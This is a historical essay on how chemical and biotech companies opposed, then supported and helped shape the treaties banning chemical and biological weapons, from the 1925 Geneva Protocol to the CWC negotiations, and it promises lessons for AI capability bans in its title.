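# How the chemical and biotechnology industries shaped the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and what this suggests for bans on AI capabilities

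## The treaties and the companies they affect

Three treaties ban chemical and biological weapons: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxic effect of a substance. Biological weapons spread disease with anthrax bacteria or other living agents. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, such as ricin from castor beans. They fall between the two categories, and both the BWC and the CWC cover them.

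Governments sign these treaties, but much of what the treaties regulate belongs to companies. Nearly all the chemicals used to make chemical weapons are also used to make ordinary goods such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. Earlier arms control had seldom affected private industry. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet inspectors into two contractor-run plants in the United States, and nuclear safeguards applied to a fairly small number of civilian sites. The study predicted that the convention would open more than 25,000 chemical plants worldwide to inspection.

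### Dual use

A material, machine or technique is dual use when it has both legitimate civilian uses and uses in weapons. One example is phosgene, a gas that makes fluid build up in the lungs. Armies used it in the First World War, and factories use it as an intermediate, a substance they turn into other products. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment put the industrial output of phosgene and similar former war gases at millions of tons a year. Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, has also been used as a weapon. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies' *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres.

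In biology the dual-use item is often the equipment. Brewers make beer and drug companies make vaccines in fermenters, which are vessels for growing microbes under controlled conditions. A government with a weapons programme could grow a disease agent in much the same kind of vessel. The Soviet Union did this on a large scale. After joining the BWC, it went on developing biological weapons and built capacity to produce them inside its civilian drug and biotechnology industry, as the British chemical-weapons scholar J P Perry Robinson notes in *The CWC Verification Regime* (1998).

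A country can make chemical weapons with equipment that is on general sale, whereas nuclear weapons need a large, costly and specialised industrial base. Anyone checking that a country is not making chemical weapons therefore has to look at ordinary factories.

### What each treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments signed it on 17 June 1925, after gas had killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. It does not ban making or owning the weapons, so companies could still lawfully supply gas for armies' stockpiles, and the major powers kept stockpiling. It also has no inspections. Many states joined on the condition that they could answer a gas attack in kind. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a short history, explains that in practice the treaty therefore mostly forbids striking first.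 The United States, whose chemical industry had lobbied against the Protocol, ratified it only in 1975.

The BWC goes further by banning the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and keeping of biological and toxin weapons. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect almost three years later, on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (*Biological Weapons Convention*). None of its 15 articles sets up inspections, but a state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty reaches companies only through national law, because each member must take whatever measures it needs to stop biological weapons work on its own territory. Perry Robinson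 observed that by 1998 rather few members had reported taking any such measures.

From 1995 to 2001, governments tried and failed to add declarations and visits to the BWC through a protocol. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reported in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that in August 2026 a working group of BWC members was still negotiating over compliance and verification, among other subjects. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027.

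The CWC opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any stocks they hold and the factories that made them. It is the only one of the three treaties with inspections, which extend to civilian chemical plants. It has 24 articles and three annexes: one lists chemicals, one sets inspection procedures and one protects confidential information, including the trade secrets of inspected firms. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the treaty part by part.

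### A ban defined by purpose

The people who drafted the BWC and the CWC could not simply ban dangerous substances. Banning phosgene or chlorine outright would have shut factories all over the world, and a ban on a fixed list of war gases would have left out any developed later.

Their answer was the general purpose criterion, a rule that defines a banned weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance. The CWC negotiators copied it from the BWC. The CWC counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine,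 along with protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. The BWC's version is looser. As UNODA quotes it, members may not hold agents or toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

The treaty therefore prohibits toxic chemicals by default and makes an exception for peaceful use. The exception also limits quantity, so a company that holds more of a toxic chemical than its business could ever use cannot justify it by claiming a peaceful purpose.

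The criterion closes loopholes because it needs no list. A poison that a laboratory invents next year, or one that a government has kept secret, is already illegal as a weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts, whether or not it appears in the treaty's annexes. Chlorine is on none of the CWC's lists, and industry uses it too widely for anyone to control it tightly, but OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes attackers using it as a weapon in recent years. Under the criterion, those attacks were chemical warfare, while treating water with chlorine remains legal.

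The same criterion also protects trade. Without it, Perry Robinson argues, the treaty would require states to suppress chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which were early war gases but are heavily used in industry. The drug industry may use some substances, including botulinum toxin, only because the criterion allows it. Perry Robinson also expected that if the criterion were neglected, useful technologies would have less protection against badly thought-out calls to ban them. Companies therefore have their own interest in the definition, even though it looks alarmingly wide at first.

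A ban based on purpose is hard to check, because an official can compare a list with a company's accounts but has to infer a purpose. The CWC therefore uses lists for its regular checks. Its three schedules together name 43 chemicals or families of chemicals, graded by the risk they pose and by how much industry uses them. The schedules help inspectors decide where to look first, but purpose still determines what is illegal.

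### How states check on one another

A verification system is the set of procedures that treaty members use to check each other's compliance. The CWC's system begins with declarations, which are reports that each state must file on relevant plants and chemicals, using data from its companies. Routine inspections are scheduled checks of declared plants and imply no suspicion. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of a state that suspects another of cheating. The OPCW receives the declarations and sends the inspectors. In each country, a National Authority, often an office within the trade or foreign ministry, collects the company data and deals with the OPCW.

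The National Authority is the part of the treaty system that matters to a company from day to day. According to Perry Robinson, negotiators deliberately made firms answerable first to their own governments, which limited bureaucracy and meant that handing over sensitive data would feel no different from other dealings with the state. Detailed international rules cover the chemicals listed in the schedules, but each state decides what measures are necessary for the great many toxic chemicals that are not listed. A firm's experience of the treaty therefore depends heavily on the laws and officials of the country where it operates.

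### The industry in 1991

American chemical companies had the most at stake because there were so many of them. The Office of Technology Assessment counted roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in the United States, with at least 25 in every state and about a third of the world's production capacity. In 1991 the industry shipped products worth $292.3 billion and employed 846,400 people, on a payroll of $31 billion. It was also one of the few large American industries with a trade surplus. Net chemical exports were about $16 billion in 1992, when the country had an overall goods trade deficit of $96.3 billion. Policymakers in Washington knew that a treaty that damaged this industry would have serious economic consequences.

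The US chemical industry included very different businesses. The 180 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade body, owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity. The industry also included about 230 custom manufacturers, which made small batches to order for drug, pesticide and other companies. These manufacturers typically had fewer than 100 employees and annual sales below $40 million. Foreign owners controlled around a third of US chemical production.

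The CWC also applies to firms that would not think of themselves as chemical companies. Businesses that only process or consume certain listed chemicals can have obligations, and the study's examples include plastics, cars, aerospace, paper, mining and photographic materials. Parts of the drug and biotechnology industry are subject to the regular checks, and the whole industry is open to challenge inspection in any country that has joined the treaty.

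Many smaller firms did not know that the treaty affected them. In early 1993 the US government's arms control agency held seminars in five cities to explain the treaty and invited 2,400 companies that dealt in listed chemicals, but only 110 took part. The large companies had followed the negotiations through the CMA, while small firms lacked the staff and money to do the same. This is some reason for caution when a trade association speaks for "the chemical industry".

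### Arms makers and civilian firms

A ban on a weapon eliminates the product of any company that sells it, however the treaty is worded, so the company is better off with no treaty. A company whose civilian products could be misused, such as a paint or pesticide maker, loses no sales when chemical weapons become illegal. It worries about who will inspect its plants, how often, and what the inspectors will write down. Such a company can favour the ban and still fight hard over the inspection rules.

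A single firm can fall into both groups, or move from one to the other. Part of the American chemical industry made war gas in the First World War, but the industry had stopped by the late 1970s. Some defence contractors handle listed chemicals for other purposes, for instance for composite materials or to develop gas detectors and protective gear, and they too are subject to routine inspection. The Soviet case shows that a government can hide a weapons programme inside a civilian industry. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it possible that a rogue company could make chemical weapons for a foreign power without its own government knowing.

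### What a civilian company can lose and gain

The US industry's main concern about inspections was losing trade secrets, because the multinational teams would include people from countries that compete with American firms. An inspector who sees the equipment, raw materials and production records might work out a process that took years to develop. The Office of Technology Assessment took this worry seriously but did not think it decisive, because industrial spies have many other methods and inspections might add only marginally to the threat if companies prepared well. The treaty also allows managed access, under which a plant may cover equipment or limit entry.

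Staff time is a more certain cost. At one American chemical company with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people already spent most of their working time meeting government demands for environmental and statistical data, so the biggest firms expected the CWC to add little. The same forms take up a larger share of staff time at a small firm with no regulatory department.

Delays also hurt small companies most. A custom manufacturer often cannot predict what it will be making in six months, and the treaty requires notice before certain unplanned production begins, so a rush order may have to wait. Taking samples can interrupt production at a plant of any size. Routine inspections carry no stigma, but a firm that receives a challenge inspection becomes known as one that some government suspects of weapons work, and a clean result may not repair its reputation.

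The CMA supported a treaty partly because it wanted a better public image. Its representatives saw benefits in backing a ban on chemical weapons and serious harm in opposing one.

Export markets gave companies a more commercial motive to support the CWC. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-member countries, so a plant in one of them could eventually lose supplies it needs and have to close. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the United States might in time make trade easier by relaxing its export controls for other members, and called this a strong incentive for the industry to support the treaty.

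The last gain is that a company can expect its foreign competitors to face the same requirements. The CWC applies the same reporting and inspection rules to every member, unlike the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which has one set of rules for the nuclear powers and another for everyone else. A year after the CWC entered into force, Perry Robinson found that this "level playing field" did not yet exist. Members had not agreed on how to treat mixtures that contain a low concentration of a listed chemical, or on which products of biotechnology they had to declare. Each National Authority was deciding such questions for its own industry, and several important countries had not yet passed the laws their authorities needed in order to act.

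## From opposing a gas ban to refusing weapons work, 1925 to 1990

American diplomats did much to bring about the Geneva Protocol, but the US Senate did not approve it, and the strength of the opposition surprised the treaty's sponsors. On 29 March 1922 the Senate had voted 72 to 0 for a treaty from the Washington naval conference that banned gas warfare in the same words as the Protocol, but that treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. President Calvin Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926, apparently expecting it to pass as easily. When senators debated it that December, its supporters could not find the two-thirds majority they needed, and it went back to the Foreign Relations Committee without a vote. It stayed there until President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

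### The campaign against the Protocol

The Army's Chemical Warfare Service led the opposition to protect its own existence. The Army had set it up in 1918 to make gas and to protect soldiers from it, and a treaty against gas would have left Congress with little reason to keep paying for it. Gas caused almost a third of American casualties in the war, and afterwards most Americans wanted to be rid of it. So did the Army's chief of staff, Peyton March, who called gas warfare savage and barbarous.

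The historian Thomas Faith's *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (2010) describes how General Amos Fries, the service's head, started a publicity campaign with a few former officers in September 1919. One of them organised the service's veterans to lobby congressmen. Another, Charles Richardson, worked for the International Coal Products Corporation and used his contacts in the chemical industry to promote the service. Fries also looked for peacetime uses for war gas. His researchers had some success with insecticides, failed to make a paint that repelled barnacles, and treated colds with chlorine in 1924 and 1925.

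The campaign mainly argued that gas was humane. The Army had counted 70,552 American soldiers as gassed, of whom 1,221, or fewer than 2 percent, died. Opponents of the Protocol often compared death rates, which EBSCO gives as 3 percent for gas casualties and 25 percent for men hit by artillery shells. Faith points out that the Army's figures came from field hospitals, so they missed anyone who died of gas before reaching one. British interviews with German prisoners in 1917 had suggested that in some cases a quarter or more of the gassed men died. The Army's records include an abridgment of those findings with Fries's name on it.

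The service's officers also argued that treaties would not stop anyone from using gas, according to the University of Illinois Press's description of Faith's later book. The American Chemical Society (ACS) argued much the same. At least 500 of its members had served in the wartime gas service, and the war had brought chemists public recognition and government research money. *Poison in War* (Auckland Star, 1925) reports that more than a thousand members met in Los Angeles in August 1925 and declared the Protocol a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They objected that it would replace humane methods with "the old butchery" and hold back research for national defence. The society then lobbied every senator.

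The American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars had no commercial interest in gas. They opposed the treaty because they wanted the country prepared for the next war. *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report from late 1926, describes Legion members asking Coolidge to withdraw his support so that the United States would not have to fight under restrictions. It is doubtful that the Legion's leaders spoke for its members. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped to write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, said that 90 percent of the members at any Legion post would vote for the treaty. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927) quoted him in its appeal for ratification. The pamphlet also rejected the argument that gas was more humane than shrapnel, because that argument compared their effects in the trenches, while the danger was that aircraft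 would spray gas over cities.

The companies' role is harder to establish. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, the biologist Matthew Meselson describes the National Association for Chemical Defense as a large, well-organised lobby formed solely to prevent ratification. The treaty's supporters had nothing comparable. Meselson does not say who paid for the lobby. Some chemical makers had earned fortunes from the war and had friends in Congress. In the debate, Senator Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana spoke up for industrial chemistry. The women's league warned that rejecting the treaty would draw huge amounts of capital into chemical war materials. But the peacetime market for gas was small. From the late 1920s to the early 1930s, the Chemical Warfare Service's entire budget averaged about $1.2 million a year.

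### Who defeated it

Accounts differ on what caused the defeat. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a segment of the industry lobbied successfully against ratification. A treaty history published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) names both the Army service and the chemical industry. Faith's account is mostly about the Army officers. Meselson describes the lobby and also quotes the American diplomat Benjamin Cohen, who blamed the country's retreat into isolationism and its fear of any treaty from Geneva, the home of the League of Nations.

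The Senate had accepted the same ban in 1922, which helps in weighing these accounts. That vote came only seven weeks after the treaty was signed, while opponents in 1926 had almost eighteen months to organise, which points to the lobbying. But the 1922 treaty also came from a conference in Washington, with a US senator in the American delegation, so Cohen's explanation fits the two votes equally well.

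The administration also handled the matter badly. Coolidge did not mention the Protocol in his annual message, two days before the debate began. General John Pershing, the wartime commander, wrote a strong letter supporting the Protocol, warning that gas might one day poison whole populations. Meselson found the Protocol's supporters in the Senate much more timid than Pershing. They mostly corrected misreadings of the text and promised that the country could still prepare for gas warfare. They had no answer ready when Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee, called gas the "least cruel" weapon of the last war.

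On this evidence, the Army service supplied most of the organisation and arguments, and the chemists lent their scientific authority. Companies helped, but saying that the chemical industry defeated the treaty would overstate their role. The campaign changed few minds outside the Senate. Faith concludes that the public remained sceptical of gas and that this scepticism turned into support for a treaty.

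### Cold War contracts

The partnership between the Army and the chemical makers continued into the 1960s. The political scientist Karen Winzoski traced its end in a 2011 article, "Opting Out of the Iron Triangle", which HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?* summarises. An iron triangle is an alliance between a government agency, the companies it pays and the legislators who fund it. In this one, the Army Chemical Corps worked with the Armed Forces Chemical Association, a group of officers and industry executives that chemical companies financed. They lobbied for more research on chemical and biological warfare, and the Pentagon raised its annual spending on that research from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964.

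These sums were small for both the military and the chemical industry. The 1964 figure was about 0.3 percent of that year's defence spending of $54.2 billion (HuffPost UK's "almost 3 percent" is ten times too high). According to Winzoski, contractors received 65 percent of one $57 million budget, or about $37 million, which she considers a significant amount. But the American chemical industry's products were worth $27.7 billion in 1960, so the contracts equalled only about 0.13 percent of that. They mattered far more to the firms that held them, and to officers who needed allies in Congress, than to the industry as a whole.

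### Vietnam and the industry's reputation

In 1962 the Pentagon signed contracts with ten chemical manufacturers to develop defoliants, which strip the leaves from plants, for use in Vietnam. The best known was Agent Orange. Making one of its ingredients produced a highly toxic by-product, a dioxin, which researchers linked to cancers and to birth defects in animals. The Pentagon stopped buying herbicides from private firms in 1970, after reports of widespread environmental damage.

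Pentagon-commissioned studies could not establish whether dioxin had caused returning veterans' illnesses or their children's birth defects. The veterans sued the manufacturers anyway. In 1984 seven companies, including Dow Chemical and Monsanto, settled for $180 million. Monsanto paid 46 percent, or about $83 million. The companies then sued the federal government to make it share the cost, and lost. They had made the product to the government's order but paid for the consequences alone. Winzoski argues that this experience discouraged them from similar work.

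Dow also made napalm, a jellied fuel for firebombs. In 1966 and 1967, students held hundreds of demonstrations when Dow recruiters visited their campuses. Dow depended on hiring young chemists, so it could not easily ignore the protests, however little it earned from napalm.

The ACS changed its position during the same war. In September 1970 its board and council voted to support the Geneva Protocol, in a resolution that expressly replaced the one of August 1925. They were following the government, since President Richard Nixon had just asked the Senate to ratify the Protocol. But the President interpreted it as leaving the United States free to use tear gas, herbicides and napalm in war. In 1973 the society went further than he had by calling for approval without qualification. Its president, Alan Nixon (1973), explained this position to Senator William Fulbright. Charles Price (1974),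 a former president of the society, made the same case to Senator Jacob Javits after testifying to a House subcommittee. President Gerald Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975.

The society's reversal is limited evidence about companies, because no company belonged to the ACS. It had about 109,000 individual members in 1974, and according to its letters from those years, 60 to 70 percent of members worked in industry. The votes are therefore some evidence of what the industry's chemists thought, but they show little about its boards of directors.

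Two disasters away from the battlefield further damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1942 and 1952 the Hooker Chemical company buried toxic waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and developers later built houses and a school there. In the 1970s residents noticed chemicals seeping through their lawns and unusual numbers of illnesses and birth defects. Hooker's parent company, Occidental Petroleum, paid $200 million towards the clean-up, although Hooker had warned the school board about the waste when it sold the land. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide agreed in 1989 to pay $470 million.

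### The Army looks for suppliers

By the 1980s the Army wanted to replace its ageing chemical stockpile, parts of which might leak, with binary weapons. A binary shell carries two chemicals, each less dangerous than a nerve agent, in separate canisters. Firing the shell bursts the seals between them, and the chemicals mix in flight to form the nerve agent. Soldiers can store the canisters apart, which makes accidents and theft less dangerous.

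The Army needed companies to supply the ingredients. In December 1981 it invited manufacturers to bid to supply the chemicals for sarin, a nerve agent, and it was still looking for a supplier in 1982. The Pentagon also asked large chemical firms whether they would make a component of VX, another nerve agent. According to HuffPost UK, all of them refused. In 1983 the Senate voted $35 million for a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where the Army could make the ingredients itself. George Bush, then vice president, cast tie-breaking votes in the Senate for the binary programme.

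Other kinds of company did take the work. The Marquardt Company of Van Nuys, California, made the canisters and filled one of the two types. Congress appropriated $224.2 million for the binary artillery shell between 1986 and 1990, according to *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The refusals came from civilian chemical makers, and a contractor with less to lose from being linked to nerve gas could still profit from the programme.

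Production began in 1987, but the Army still depended on the civilian market for thionyl chloride, an ingredient that industry uses in pesticides and plastics. In January 1990 it ran out of the supply it had kept since the 1950s, and it needed another 160,000 pounds, about 73 tonnes, by June. Only two American companies made the chemical commercially, defence officials said in the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Demanding Chemical* (1990). They were Occidental Chemical, which belonged to the same parent as Hooker, and Mobay, a Pittsburgh subsidiary of the West German company Bayer. Both refused to sell, saying company policy barred sales that would contribute to the spread of chemical weapons. A Mobay spokesman told Time magazine that such sales were "not ethical".

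The refusal embarrassed Bush, now president, who had called for worldwide chemical disarmament at the United Nations a few months earlier. His administration had also barred American firms from selling weapons ingredients to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) suggested that Mobay had its own reason to be careful. German authorities were investigating Bayer over equipment sold to Iran that could help make chemical weapons, and Washington had repeatedly accused West Germany of being lax about such exports.

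The government could have forced the sale under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it compel companies to supply materials for national security. The Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed it was considering this, but the government never did it. According to Winzoski, it held back because officials expected the companies to use a court case to tell the public that the Army, not the chemical industry, was responsible for chemical weapons.

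### What the refusal achieved

In the autumn of 1989 Bush turned down a Soviet proposal that both countries immediately stop making chemical weapons. In May 1990 he offered to halt binary production, and on 1 June the two governments agreed to end all chemical weapons production. Winzoski argues that the lack of thionyl chloride forced Bush to make what looked like a concession.

The timing partly supports her, since the policy changed within weeks of the refusal. But GAO's audit describes a programme in trouble for other reasons. In October 1989, before the Army ran short of thionyl chloride, the auditors had advised Congress to withhold $47 million for the shell because Marquardt was late with its canisters and the Army's new chemical plant at Pine Bluff was unfinished. Congress approved the money but barred the Army from spending it until both problems were solved. Marquardt had to be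 on course to clear its backlog by October 1990, and GAO doubted that it could finish before January 1991. The plant's completion slipped from October 1989 to the end of August 1990, and the plant still had to pass its tests after that. Even with a full supply of thionyl chloride, the Army would have missed the conditions for the $47 million.

Bush could also have invoked the 1950 law or asked for more time. A Pentagon spokesman said that other companies might be able to supply the chemical, although the United States apparently never tried to buy it abroad. The refusal probably brought the decision forward and made it harder for the administration to defend making weapons that it wanted other countries to give up. But the United States still had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and the Defense Department hoped to spend some of the unused $47 million on keeping the binary production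 lines on standby.

### Why the industry changed sides

Winzoski explains the reversal as long-term self-interest. Studies of American regulation had found that an industry will support rules that cost it money if they repair its reputation and so protect its future profits. On this view, the chemical makers gave up weapons work and accepted a treaty with expensive inspections because Vietnam and the later disasters had made the public distrust them.

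The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that Vietnam had changed the industry's attitude, but it gave three reasons why the CMA, the main trade body, began to back a ban in 1978. The industry had left the weapons business, it feared for its image, and it preferred to help shape the treaty rather than have a bad one imposed on it. The last reason is why the CMA later worked with the negotiators in Geneva.

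The lack of a weapons business explains the CMA's position in 1978, but not the large firms' refusal in 1981, when the Army offered to bring that business back. The small size of the offer may have played a part. HuffPost UK puts the government's offer for the binary project at $124.5 million, much of it for state-run plants, when the industry was worth $295 billion a year. But the contracts of the early 1960s had also been tiny beside the industry's sales, and companies had paid for lobbying to get more of them. The larger change was the increased risk that weapons work would bring lawsuits, hurt recruitment and anger the public.

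Companies joined the talks because they wanted to shape the treaty, but this does not explain why they had refused to supply the Army years earlier, when a treaty was still far off. By 1990 the two decisions were connected, since an industry helping to write a ban would have looked foolish selling ingredients for nerve gas.

The dates also limit how much public image can explain. Bhopal and the Agent Orange settlement both came in 1984, after the CMA had endorsed a ban and after the first refusals, so they may have hardened the industry's position but cannot have started it. The napalm protests and the initial alarm over Agent Orange came early enough to have done so. But an American scandal doesn't easily explain why trade associations in Japan, Canada and Western Europe were also supporting a ban by 1989.

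Both accounts rely heavily on what the industry said about itself. Winzoski worked from trade and scientific magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News* and *Chemical Week*, which regularly covered worries about the industry's image. The Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel included Will Carpenter, who had chaired the CMA's working group on chemical weapons. Minutes of board meetings from 1981 and 1990 would be better evidence. If directors turned the Army down because the contracts were too small, the minutes should show them discussing what price would change their minds. If they feared for their reputation, the minutes should show them asking whether the sale could stay secret, and firms with well-known consumer products should have been the most reluctant. Fear of lawsuits would show up in legal advice and in requests for the government to cover any damages. Neither Occidental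 nor Mobay cited liability in public, but a company worried about being sued might not want to say so.

Some executives may also have thought it wrong to help make nerve gas. Winzoski concluded in her 2007 doctoral thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, that companies in defence work can pursue "more enlightened ends" than profit. In her later article, she leans towards reputation and long-run earnings as the explanation. The thionyl chloride case fits either explanation, because refusing one order for a chemical with many other buyers cost the companies very little. A firm that gave up a large and profitable contract without public pressure would be much better evidence of principle.

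## How chemical companies took part in the negotiations, 1987 to 1992

The CMA had backed a ban on chemical weapons since 1978. For most of the next decade, this placed little burden on its members because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that Western governments wanted. A US draft treaty of 1984 proposed inspections that a suspected state could not refuse. According to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), Moscow objected that these inspections were too intrusive and would interfere with peaceful economic activity.

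Soviet policy then changed quickly. In February 1987 the Soviet government agreed to identify its chemical weapons stockpiles and open them to international inspectors once a treaty was in force. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reported at the time that the United States had proposed some of its terms expecting the Soviets to refuse them. The Soviet acceptance set off an intense debate among American military and intelligence officials.

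It also meant that foreign inspectors might actually inspect American chemical plants. In October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's announcement, the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. The timing suggests that the two events were connected, although the Office of Technology Assessment does not say so.

Companies had no seat at the talks, which about 40 governments held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The governments kept a continuously updated draft known as the rolling text. A company that wanted to change a clause had to persuade a government to propose the change.

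### From the boardroom to Geneva

The CMA set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies. The group met regularly with US officials to discuss the unsettled parts of the draft. Its chairman was Will Carpenter of Monsanto, which had paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement three years earlier.

In September 1988 Carpenter told the board what the group had done in a year, according to the minutes kept by the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988). It had reached agreement with its Canadian, Japanese and European counterparts in four areas, which the minutes do not list. It was preparing a trial inspection of several American plants and thought it might need more plants. It had also briefed the staffs of both presidential candidates, George Bush and Michael Dukakis, so that the next administration would know the industry's views whoever won.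 Carpenter thought governments could agree on a treaty within four years. They finished it in September 1992.

The treaty was a small item on the board's agenda, which gave Carpenter 15 minutes in a two-day meeting mostly about pollution reporting, product liability, clean-air law and membership fees. At the same meeting the directors unanimously approved Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme proposed by their Public Perception Committee, and gave it $250,000 and three staff. The minutes do not connect the programme with the treaty, but they show that the directors who supported the treaty were also spending money to improve the industry's reputation.

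The low priority probably gave the work group considerable freedom. A few executives who knew the subject could agree on a position with their foreign counterparts, and nothing in the minutes suggests that the board argued over it.

Negotiators and industry representatives began to meet regularly in Geneva. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, judged these meetings highly useful. Greco writes that the industry took a cooperative approach when improving US-Soviet relations and the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war gave the talks momentum. The associations supported the treaty in principle and insisted that it protect confidential business information. Governments took up the issue of confidentiality, and a Conference on Disarmament report from early 1989 lists confidentiality in the inspection of chemical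 plants among the subjects before one of the three working groups.

The executives could offer the diplomats practical knowledge, such as which records a plant kept and what taking a sample would interrupt. A negotiator might not know these things when writing that inspectors should check a plant's production. Carpenter later said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound. He was describing his own work, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which he advised, agreed that industry experts had helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

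### The Canberra conference

Most chemical companies had no part in these contacts. According to McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, the Australian government thought preparations for a treaty had a gap because they had not substantially involved the world's chemical industry. It offered to host a conference of governments and companies, which was held in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989.

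Australia had already dealt with the industry over exports. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq had used mustard gas, news reports suggested that Iraq was also making sarin with Western chemicals and with equipment from West German firms. In 1985 Australia brought together 15 exporting countries, later known as the Australia Group, to coordinate their controls. Companies therefore faced growing trade restrictions whether or not governments agreed on a treaty.

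In *Speech at Opening Dinner* (1989), the prime minister, Bob Hawke, used this to argue that the industry had nothing to fear from a treaty and much to gain. Without a treaty, he said, legitimate businesses were much more likely to come under suspicion and honest traders to suffer discrimination. Credible inspections would let companies make and sell chemicals freely for any civilian purpose.

The best figure for the number of countries at the conference is 66, from McCormack, who cites the official directory of delegations. McCormack also lists four international organisations, which makes 70 delegations and probably explains the higher figures in other accounts. Hawke welcomed "nearly 70 Governments" at the opening dinner, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* rounded this up to 70. In a press statement a few days after the conference, Hawke (1989) said that 65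 governments had reaffirmed their commitment to a treaty. That number may leave out Australia as the host, or a state that attended without joining in the reaffirmation. The Office of Technology Assessment counted some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries.

The claim that 95 percent of the industry took part has a similar problem. The newspaper referred to 95 percent of the world's chemical producers, while the Office of Technology Assessment referred to about 95 percent of production capacity. The capacity figure is much more plausible, because a few large companies own most of the capacity.

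On the Wednesday of the conference, the industry representatives issued a joint statement. They expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare", called for the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons factories, and promised to work with governments for a global ban. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said that the world's chemical industry had never made a joint statement before.

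American, European, Japanese and Australian chemical industry associations had spent months negotiating the text in private. Representatives from developing countries, who feared that a ban would hold back their economic development, were the last to agree. According to the Los Angeles Times, the parties included Iran and Iraq, which had recently ended a war in which Iraq used gas. Libya and Syria, both suspected of having or developing chemical weapons, stayed away.

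The statement made it harder for Western industry associations to argue later that inspections were unacceptable in principle, though it committed no company to accept a particular inspection. The industry representatives included Iraq's, so they were unlikely to agree on much detail. Many associations also offered at Canberra to begin monitoring and regulating themselves before the treaty was complete.

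The conference also led to a permanent industry forum, which met regularly in Geneva to give the negotiators practical advice. Its members were the CMA, the European federation CEFIC, and the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, all of which represented rich industrial countries. Companies from developing countries had joined the Canberra statement but had no association in the forum that advised on the treaty's wording. A few months before Canberra, Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, had written in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* that many developing countries felt the negotiations did not fully reflect their concerns.

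### Trial inspections

Negotiators could not tell from a draft whether an inspection would work, so a number of governments rehearsed inspections on their own territory and reported the results to the conference. These national trial inspections prepared officials for the treaty and showed where the rolling text needed changes.

Australia held an early trial inspection in a civilian plant. It submitted a paper on the trial in June 1986, before the CMA had adopted its policy, according to a catalogue entry at CBW Events, an archive on chemical and biological warfare. By 1990, Egypt had also reported on a trial and France had reported on its second, according to a Conference on Disarmament list of documents. Companies had to provide the plants for civilian trials, so Carpenter was looking for more of them in 1988.

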